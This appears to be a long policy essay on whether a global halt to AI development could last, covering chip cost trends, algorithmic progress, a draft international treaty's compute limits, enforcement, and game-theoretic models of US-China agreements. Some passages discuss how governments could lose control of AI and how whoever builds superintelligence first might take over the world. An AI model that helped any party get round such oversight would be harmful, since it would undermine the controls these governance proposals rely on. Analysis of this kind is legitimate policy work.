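The reply is that spending on AI now funds much of the progress. *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman 2026) cites a projection that the AI build-out will be the largest investment boom in American history relative to the size of the economy, if companies carry out their announced plans. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a manufacturer will build one only if it expects enough buyers. AI chips also have features that phones hardly need, such as very fast memory and the capacity for huge amounts of low-precision arithmetic.

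AI spending doesn't seem to have raised the rate much. Price-performance grew about as fast before the boom as it has on average during it. Two explanations fit the price data. AI spending may have little effect on the rate, or each improvement may cost more than the last, so that AI spending was needed just to maintain the old rate. If the second explanation is right, a halt that removed AI spending would push the rate well below 1.4.

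Whether costs would keep falling also depends on what the halt forbids. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, describes a halt in which governments would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing AI systems that weren't dangerous. Companies would then keep buying chips to run those systems, and chip makers would still have a reason to improve the chips. A halt that also shut down existing systems would slow hardware progress more, but governments would find it harder to sustain because many people and businesses rely on the services those systems provide.

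A sudden loss of AI customers could even make computing cheaper for a while. AI chips sell for much more than they cost to make, and existing factories would keep producing them. Manufacturers with spare capacity would cut prices, and companies that no longer needed their chips would sell them, unless the halt required them to hand the chips over. This one-time price drop would come early in the halt, when inspectors were still finding out who owned which chips.

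### Whether a pause would bring an AI winter

Some people think a halt would be hard to end, whereas the usual worry is that it would not last. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues that only two forces drive AI forward, Moore's law in the long run and growing investment in the short run. On this account, progress looks exponential because investors keep putting in more money, and the pattern disappears after adjusting for spending. It also argues that investment depends on momentum. If a pause broke that momentum, frightened investors would be slow to return, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest collapse. Moore's law would then be the only force still driving progress.

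Recent markets make part of this believable. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, an investor's account of a fall in AI shares, Cahn (2026) describes how each buyer had relied on the next to push prices up, so prices fell quickly once the buying stopped. In June, makers of memory chips had been worth about a trillion dollars each. By the end of November, according to Cahn, nobody in Silicon Valley would admit to having owned their shares. But Cahn also reports that AI capabilities were jumping during the same months. A fall in share prices doesn't stop research right away, because companies have already bought their chips and hired their staff.

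If wolajacy is right, algorithms would improve slowly during a halt, and the halt would last longer than it would at past rates of improvement. It would still not be permanent, since wolajacy accepts that Moore's law would continue. Even if only chips got cheaper, after 23 years a university department or a wealthy hobbyist could pay for what had been a $100 million run, and restarting AI development would no longer depend on whether large investors wanted to fund it.

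Earlier AI winters ended in much this way. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but a few researchers kept working on neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. In 2012 a group in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the current boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. No AI company had paid to develop those cards. Unlike a halt, though, those winters came from a loss of confidence, and the research stayed legal.

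Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Grace (2026) had rejected this fear in *Live disagreements with people around me*, seeing little risk that AI development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. This judgement is more about motives than costs, but the cost figures support it. Both writers could also be right if a slump lasted ten or twenty years and a revival followed.

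### Limits to both trends

Both trends will slow eventually, with or without a halt. felipecalerof mentions physical limits to growth, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas and a theoretical ceiling on how efficient algorithms can be, and suggests keeping a slowdown in place until progress tapers off by itself. A halt that lasted that long would stop getting harder to enforce, but this helps only if progress tapers off before the dangerous capability becomes cheap.

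Physics limits how little energy chips can use, but current chips are far above that limit. An H100 draws about 700 watts and uses roughly 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The first figure is more than 200 million times the second. The real room for improvement is much smaller, because each operation involves thousands of single-bit steps and ordinary chips lose energy in their wiring. Prices could also keep falling after energy use levels off, if manufacturers learned to make the same chip for less.

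Nobody knows how far better algorithms could reduce the computation that advanced AI needs. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. Common estimates are that it performs around 10^15 operations a second, although they vary by several orders of magnitude. Over thirty years that is about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. This total leaves out what evolution contributed before each brain began to learn, so the comparison doesn't prove that a person could find an equally efficient method, but it does make it hard to argue that current methods are close to the limit.

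A limit on chip improvement would make a large difference if it arrived soon. If chips improve another 100-fold and then stop, the $100 million run costs $1 million after about eleven and a half years, and algorithms have to supply the other factor of 100 to bring it down to $10,000. With research compute frozen, the cost reaches $10,000 after about 17 years if β is 0.5 and after about 96 years if β is 1. Over a period as long as 96 years, other things would probably decide whether the halt lasts before falling costs did.

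Economic limits could arrive sooner than physical ones. Krugman predicts that the planned build-out won't happen, because it increasingly depends on borrowed money, lenders are becoming reluctant and the public is turning hostile. If he is right, the number of chips and experiments would grow more slowly even without a ban. Inspectors would also have fewer AI chips to find when a halt began.

### AI systems that already exist

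These calculations have so far included only human researchers, but a halt that began in late 2026 would leave behind AI systems that already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that the company's model, Claude, led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading roughly means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

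A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic reached the figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July work records, messages and other documents. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale. By this rating, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the measured work but did none of it entirely by itself.

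Claude rated its own contribution, so the 26 per cent deserves some caution, though a small bias in the ratings could not explain the large rise since February. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other tasks adds to that speedup, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

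Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code, but AI is getting better at that too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ran an internal experiment comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

AI systems that do research could speed up a frozen research programme in a way that humans can't, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, and those copies find further improvements. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop leads to explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers can easily replace experiments, growth is explosive whenever λ/β is greater than 1, and the estimate for OpenAI is 0.95, just below that threshold. If researchers can't replace experiments, the loop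 dies out for lack of compute whenever β is above zero.

Between these extremes, the loop can speed up progress a great deal without causing an explosion. Suppose researchers have the two-thirds weight that Whitfill and colleagues give them, AI can do everything a human researcher does, and better algorithms cut the cost of running AI as much as the cost of training it. With both research compute and chip prices frozen, the cost of the $100 million run would fall to $10,000 in about 23 years if β is 0.5 and 73 years if β is 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, the same drop would take 190 and 9,700 years. So once AI can do the research, the most complete freeze in the table might hold for only a few decades rather than centuries.

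No current system meets that condition, and it is very uncertain how much progress AI labour can make without more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that shortages of experimental compute, training compute, data and human labour could weaken the loop. Tadepalli leaves the shortage of experimental compute out of his calculation but notes that it could hold back progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says that nobody knows what happens when there is far more talent than compute, and that progress could either stall or speed up sharply. AI might also ease the shortage of compute, since Cahn reports that it can now help design chips.

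These possibilities make the starting date of a halt important. If a halt had begun in February 2026, when AI systems led almost none of Anthropic's research, a defector would still have needed experienced people. *The Closing Window* points out that few people can push the frontier forward, so other governments might notice if a state recruited them for a secret project. A defector whose AI systems could do the research wouldn't have to recruit them. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027. If that happens, a halt that begins in 2028 will start with AI systems far more capable of doing research.

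Governments couldn't reliably get rid of that workforce afterwards. A finished model can run on a few chips, and the best openly published ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies of a model while training it. *The Closing Window* explains that even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals.

This is a reason to halt before models can carry AI research forward without people. felipecalerof argues for waiting, because safety researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones and would achieve little if the halt came too early. But somebody would have to recognise the right moment, and no current test can establish whether a model is capable enough to do AI research without people.

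## Small actors and the tightening of limits

Governments enforcing a halt would have to decide how much computing power a person or company may own without supervision. If the limit is too high, somebody could build a dangerous system on unsupervised chips, but lowering it too far would require inspectors to visit universities, small businesses and eventually homes. Better algorithms make the choice harder every year because they let people do more with the same computing power.

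Four researchers at MIRI drafted one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable, though people could keep using existing AI systems. The halt would last until governments judged it safe to build superintelligence, and the researchers think it could last decades.

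### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

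This limit was strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the 10^24 threshold. Many of these are free to download, so the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them, but it caps further training at 10^23 FLOP so that nobody can change them much. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities, but they limited compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the threshold low to allow for improvements in algorithms.

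Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training if they don't know where the chips are, so governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Running continuously at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, the largest legal cluster outside the monitored sites would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

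A lower chip limit would give more protection but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. So even the starting limit of 16 would be hard to enforce.

### How fast the limits would have to fall

Scher and colleagues use the older estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. To keep the same level of protection, the coalition would have to lower its limits at the same rate:

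chip limit after t years = 16 / 3^t

The limit reaches one H100 after ln 16 / ln 3 years, or about 2.5. At the same rate, the threshold above which training is banned falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in ln 100 / ln 3 years, or about 4.2. Every run that once needed permission would then be illegal. If the reporting threshold had fallen equally fast, it would stand at 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can complete in about 28 hours, so a student's project might need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

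If the coalition left the limits alone, the largest legal cluster would become more dangerous. After two years of threefold annual gains, 16 H100s could do in 81 days what would have taken two years at the start. The researchers say the limit might need to be eight chips instead of 16. At the rate of progress they use, a halt that began with a limit of 16 would need the lower limit in less than eight months.

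Once the limit falls below one H100, it starts to cover equipment in people's homes. A top gaming card from 2025 does about a fifth as many operations per second as an H100, and a limit that falls threefold a year would reach that level in about four years. The table gives the times for other rates. Its last two rows use Whitfill and colleagues' equation for research, with β between 0.5 and 1, and assume that algorithms were improving threefold a year when the halt began.

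| Progress in algorithms | Limit falls from 16 chips to one | Limit falls to a gaming card | Ban falls from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.57-fold a year | 6.1 years | 9.7 years | 10.2 years |
| Research compute frozen | 5 to 14 years | 14 to 72 years | 16 to 90 years |
| Research compute cut to a tenth | 16 to 120 years | 43 to 640 years | 49 to 800 years |

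At every steady rate in the table, the limit falls to the level of a gaming card within ten years. Freezing research compute might delay this by only a few years. Governments would have to cut research far below its present level to be confident of delaying it for several decades.

Somebody also has to notice when the limits are out of date. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise them using capability tests. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. It would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments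 of its capabilities are often wrong.

The panel could only test models it knew about. Under the MIRI draft, developers of larger declared models may use only approved techniques, so testing those models would reveal little about what a secret project had discovered. The coalition might have to do some of the forbidden research itself to find out how much progress a defector could have made.

Tightening the limits would also require the United States and China to keep agreeing. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. If the limits had to fall threefold each year, the two governments would have to agree to halve them every seven or eight months, and each reduction would give inspectors power over people who had been acting legally. A government that wanted to weaken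 the halt could block the next reduction without breaking any rule.

### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They still propose restrictions because better algorithms can keep making AI more capable even if nobody trains a larger model. The ban would cover work on better AI chips and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or undermine the monitoring. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. Some work close to the boundary could continue under supervision.

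A single discovery could also force a sudden cut in the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold. A discovery of that size during a halt would mean immediately lowering the limit from 16 chips to about two. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 77-fold, and a discovery that large would lower the limit to the level of a gaming card. Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, because one might need so little compute that no chip limit would help.

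They expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if research continued. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and they think such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it worked. The draft therefore relies on the research ban to keep the limits from ever falling to the level of consumer computers.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher calls the figure speculative. If it is right and research compute falls in proportion, the last row of the table shows the worse end of the range. At 1 per cent, the limit would take about 50 to 1,100 years to fall from 16 chips to one.

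By these figures, a coalition that stopped nine-tenths of the research might not have to lower its limits much for decades, so even a ban that some researchers evade could be useful. But the equation treats all research compute as equally productive, and a few gifted researchers could achieve much more than their share of the compute would suggest. About half of the improvements in Barnett's study would have been possible within the draft's chip limit.

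Few people can advance the frontier, which makes it easier to check whether researchers obey the ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could interview people who used to do the banned research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose legal work is close to it. Whistleblowers would have protection from retaliation and a right to asylum. These methods get harder to apply as the banned research requires less skill, because several million people or more have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

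They also assume that people do the research. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people run existing AI systems freely because, when they wrote it, those systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much towards superintelligence. This is less clear now, because Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development work. If AI systems could do the research alone, the coalition would have to monitor their use as well as their training. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

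### States, companies and small groups

A breakout by a small group could matter as much as one by a great power. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think whoever reaches superintelligence first, whether a state or not, could take over the world. But possible defectors differ greatly in what they could obtain. Scher considers covert state projects, established AI organisations, and rogue academics and other researchers with few resources.

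States have the best access to chips. Many already run military data centres, and *The Closing Window* warns that they may refuse to open these to inspectors or stockpile chips if they expect a ban. A state can also pay researchers well, protect them from prosecution and use its intelligence services to learn other countries' methods. The 16-chip limit hardly affects a state project. Falling costs might increase the number of states that could afford one from a few great powers to several dozen.

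AI companies would begin a halt with the most skilled people and the best methods. Governments know who they are and where most of their chips are, and Scher describes them as generally law-abiding. A company would probably find it hard to continue in secret without its own government's help, which would make it part of a state project. Its advantage would also fade as staff took other jobs and lost practice.

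The draft's chip limit mainly restrains small groups. They can buy only a few chips, and most have never managed a large training run. They would have to rely on published methods and released models. If they succeed at all, Scher expects them to do so slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a completely new approach. Lack of skill could hold them back for some time. If progress were threefold a year, it would take 3.4 years to make up the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found within single companies.

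Small groups also live under governments that would want to stop them. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this part of the problem, because governments usually deter most people from doing something if they outlaw it and make a serious effort to enforce the law. But the risk rises with the number of groups. If 10,000 groups each had a one-in-a-million chance of a breakout in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 1 per cent. With a million groups, it would be about 63 per cent. A halt could therefore survive cheap computing if very few people tried to break it, but enforcement would have to improve as the number of capable groups grew.

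### How governments could lose control

In *The Closing Window* (June 2026), Barnett asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. The main technical paths to this are the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model, and each can make the others worse.

Hardware becomes a problem for a halt when governments lose track of enough of it. Most AI chips, measured by computing power, are still in a fairly small number of large data centres. But the risk depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, which can rise even if the large data centres keep the same share of the total. If 1 per cent of chips remain untracked while the world's stock grows tenfold, a defector could have ten times as many to use. *The Closing Window* rates this problem as difficult to reverse, because governments would have to find chips that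 had already spread to many owners. Tracking new chips is easier, since only a few factories make them.

Progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, because published methods remain available. It also makes the spread of hardware more dangerous, because a stock of unaccounted-for chips too small to matter today could be enough for a dangerous training run after several years of better methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

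The release of a dangerous model would also defeat the limits. Running a finished model takes only a few chips, so it would very likely run on a cluster small enough to be legal and unmonitored. Governments would have to lower the chip limit immediately, however slowly algorithms were improving, and even that would probably come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded the model. The calculation of how fast the limits must tighten therefore applies only until someone trains and releases such a model.

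Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be dangerous. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and suggests steps that would cost little now, such as recording where chips are and encouraging small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips. If most small users already rented, lowering the chip limit later would affect far fewer people, and inspectors would have fewer places to check.

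### Whether enforcement would become oppressive

Some opponents of a halt think that enforcing it would be worse than the danger from advanced AI. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause would require enforcement powers that unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which the post treats as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's whole future). This objection is stronger against a permanent halt than a short one, because the enforcement powers would have to last as long as the halt and grow whenever the limits tightened.

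Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central control over chips or its records of what researchers do, but they argue that continuing on the current course threatens freedom much more. A private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give societies time to prepare for it. To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues would have several countries share control, define the inspectors' powers narrowly and make their work transparent. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance.

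This reply is persuasive for the first years of a halt. Visiting data centres and interviewing tens of thousands of specialists would be intrusive, but it would leave most people's lives unchanged. The reply is much weaker once the limits reach gaming cards, because enforcement would then affect millions of households. Scher and colleagues themselves reject monitoring of that kind.

Enforcing the research ban could become oppressive sooner. Carlsmith finds monitoring chips somewhat worrying, but thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is secretly researching algorithms would be "extremely scary in itself". The coalition could avoid the worst of this by accepting less confidence. A ban that stops most research would still greatly slow the tightening, as the table shows, without requiring governments to watch everyone who might be able to do such research. A few illegal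 projects would probably go unnoticed, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much a small project could achieve.

### Getting rid of the chips

The AI researcher David Krueger makes a stricter proposal in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post from April 2026. He proposes that governments close the factories that make advanced AI chips and take existing chips out of use. They could compensate the companies and pay a good price for any missing chips that people handed in. Krueger repeated the call on Democracy Now! in August.

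Krueger presents eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them as a way to avoid mass surveillance. As dangerous AI gets cheaper, governments that leave the chips in place would be tempted to watch more and more people. If the chips and factories were gone, governments would mainly need to watch those who know how to rebuild the industry. The industry is also unusually easy to close because one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

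Scher and colleagues agree that the idea would give other countries much longer to respond to a breakout, but they decided to keep the chips because existing AI systems are useful and governments are more likely to accept an agreement that preserves them. They are also optimistic that inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

Dismantling AI chips would not by itself solve the problem of improving algorithms. If Anyone Builds It estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster than ordinary computer processors at AI work. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would close a tenfold gap in 2.1 years and a thousandfold gap in 6.3 years. Gaming cards are much closer to AI chips than ordinary processors are, so governments would probably have to collect the most powerful of those too. Krueger accepts that governments might also need to remove older technology,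 and that this gets harder the further back they go.

The larger benefit may be that researchers would lose the machines they use for experiments. Progress in algorithms would then fall well below the threefold rate, and the remaining computers would stay harmless for longer. Dismantling therefore suits a halt meant to last many decades better than the MIRI draft does, but it would mean giving up nearly all the AI services people now use. Dismantling also becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because chips and chipmaking knowledge keep spreading and downloadable models keep improving.

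### How long limits could hold

Carlsmith estimates that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, assuming a large coalition of countries. Such a coalition might make the limits last much longer, and it could plan for better algorithms from the start by agreeing on limits that tighten over time. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would also be the most valuable for AI safety research.

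Carlsmith is much more doubtful that a halt could last decades, partly because research is hard to restrict. Many actors could also eventually develop AI unsafely, and a change of leader could take a country out of the coalition. Carlsmith therefore expects any enforcement to be too imperfect for humanity to have the option of never building superintelligence.

This judgement differs from the MIRI draft mostly over how much a ban would slow research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limits would have to cover home computers in about four years, which fits Carlsmith's estimate. If a ban cut research as much as Scher guesses, the same limits could work for decades, at least against companies and small groups. No limit on small clusters would stop a secret state programme with thousands of chips.

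Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement may not last as long as needed. They say leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project is about to build superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

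## How long rival states could keep an agreement

A halt can prevent secret state projects only if the United States and China each keep preferring the agreement to cheating. That preference depends on what each could gain by cheating and whether the other would notice in time to respond.

### Whether governments would want to cheat

Carlsmith argues that the race to build advanced AI may be a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either could catch a hare alone. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

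Carlsmith gives an example with invented odds. If a country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise that country leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent, and the resulting world order lies somewhere between the two. A government that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and world leadership may not be worth that risk.

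At these odds, a government would want to cheat only if it thought a world led by its rival was worth less than about a ninth of a world it led itself. If extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own country is worth 1, and a world led by the rival is worth v, then racing alone is worth 0.5. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2, assuming the shared world order is worth the average of a world led by one's own country and a world led by the rival. This is more than 0.5 whenever v is above about 0.11.

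Real governments may not see the odds this way. Carlsmith warns that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary might race whatever the rival did, and might not want an agreement at all. A government that assumes its rival will cheat also has a reason to cheat first. This is partly why Lifland's proposed pause would begin before any deal existed, as a signal to China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

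### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes in detail how an agreement between the United States and China might work. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They then let AI improve under a shared limit, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. AI researchers have to publish their work, and each country accepts that the other could destroy its data centres if the deal failed.

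The agreement in the Plan A scenario is meant to work even if each side tries to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. This estimate is shaky because *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

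Plan A has an end date because its supporters expect the agreement to weaken. An Astral Codex Ten post notes that arms control agreements tend to fall apart, and that hidden chips become more dangerous the longer their owners have to use them. Once university hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, two governments that don't trust each other can no longer keep a deal, because either could hide a few scattered machines. The post therefore recommends achieving the deal's purpose within a decade or two.

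Even an agreement of that length looks far off. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (September 2026), Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but thought Trump and Xi might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

### How long a cheat would need to catch up

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long such an agreement could last between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. The pause starts when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than in Plan A. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

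Suppose the follower secretly starts again while the leader stays paused. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already discovered. If G is the gap in capability between the two countries, then

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the gap starts at G₀ and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

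T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. Catching up with a leader that has stopped therefore takes longer than the six months that separate the two countries. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would take 12 months. For catching up to take that long, diffusion has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first and close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month.

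In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as its computing power grows. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months even during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips for other uses. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later has more chips to close the same gap, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

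The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme, and the baseline sets that restart time to zero. Inspectors who could find any secret project within a year would be fast enough for one that began on the first day of the pause. They might be too slow for one that began a year later, because a project discovered ten months after it began would already have overtaken the leader.

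### What it costs to deter cheating

Next, Gan works out whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control of the world is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both race. A government's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the combined value of survival and its share of control, minus its costs.

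| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other cheats | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing than by pausing, whatever the other does. Monitoring gives the other country a chance to respond to cheating. If it discovers the secret project in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from an open race but only 0.6 from staying paused.

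Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project, in findings per month, and let w be the response window. The chance that they discover the project in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

Solving this for m gives the least monitoring that deters a cheat:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

The number ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

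There is also a limit to how much monitoring the two countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 × m for each country, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum m they need reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, a voluntary agreement can't work.

| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
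|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would prefer racing, which has a payoff of 1.0, to paying for the inspections. Before month 18.9, the agreement is possible but not certain. Enough monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by racing if the other races.

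### What would lengthen or shorten the agreement

Cheaper monitoring helps a great deal. If it costs half as much, the countries can cooperate with a window as short as 3.45 months, and the agreement lasts at least to month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because the example is a 36-month pause, and a country that started cheating later couldn't catch up before the planned restart. With no planned restart, the same equations show the agreement lasting about 37 months. If monitoring costs twice the baseline, the agreement can't begin.

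Monitoring might be fairly cheap in data centres that governments know about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question staff and examine the hardware would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. Hidden data centres are harder to monitor because inspectors have to find them first.

The leader also has to respond quickly. If it needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement lasts until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A government that had dismissed its researchers or put its chips to other uses could easily take that long.

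The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research. In the baseline, the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's. If the follower matched the leader, the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause would fall by about a third in Gan's simulations, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. A similar reduction in the 10 per cent risk used in the payoff table raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, monitoring is more valuable, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5.

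An agreement between more equal rivals would be harder to keep. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin an agreement.

If the countries were equally capable as well, one that cheated would be ahead from the first day. Deterrence could then work only if winning took more than a small lead. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive once the cheating country has made as much progress as the leader would make in the first 12 months at full speed. In that case the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' worth of progress is enough, the agreement can't begin.

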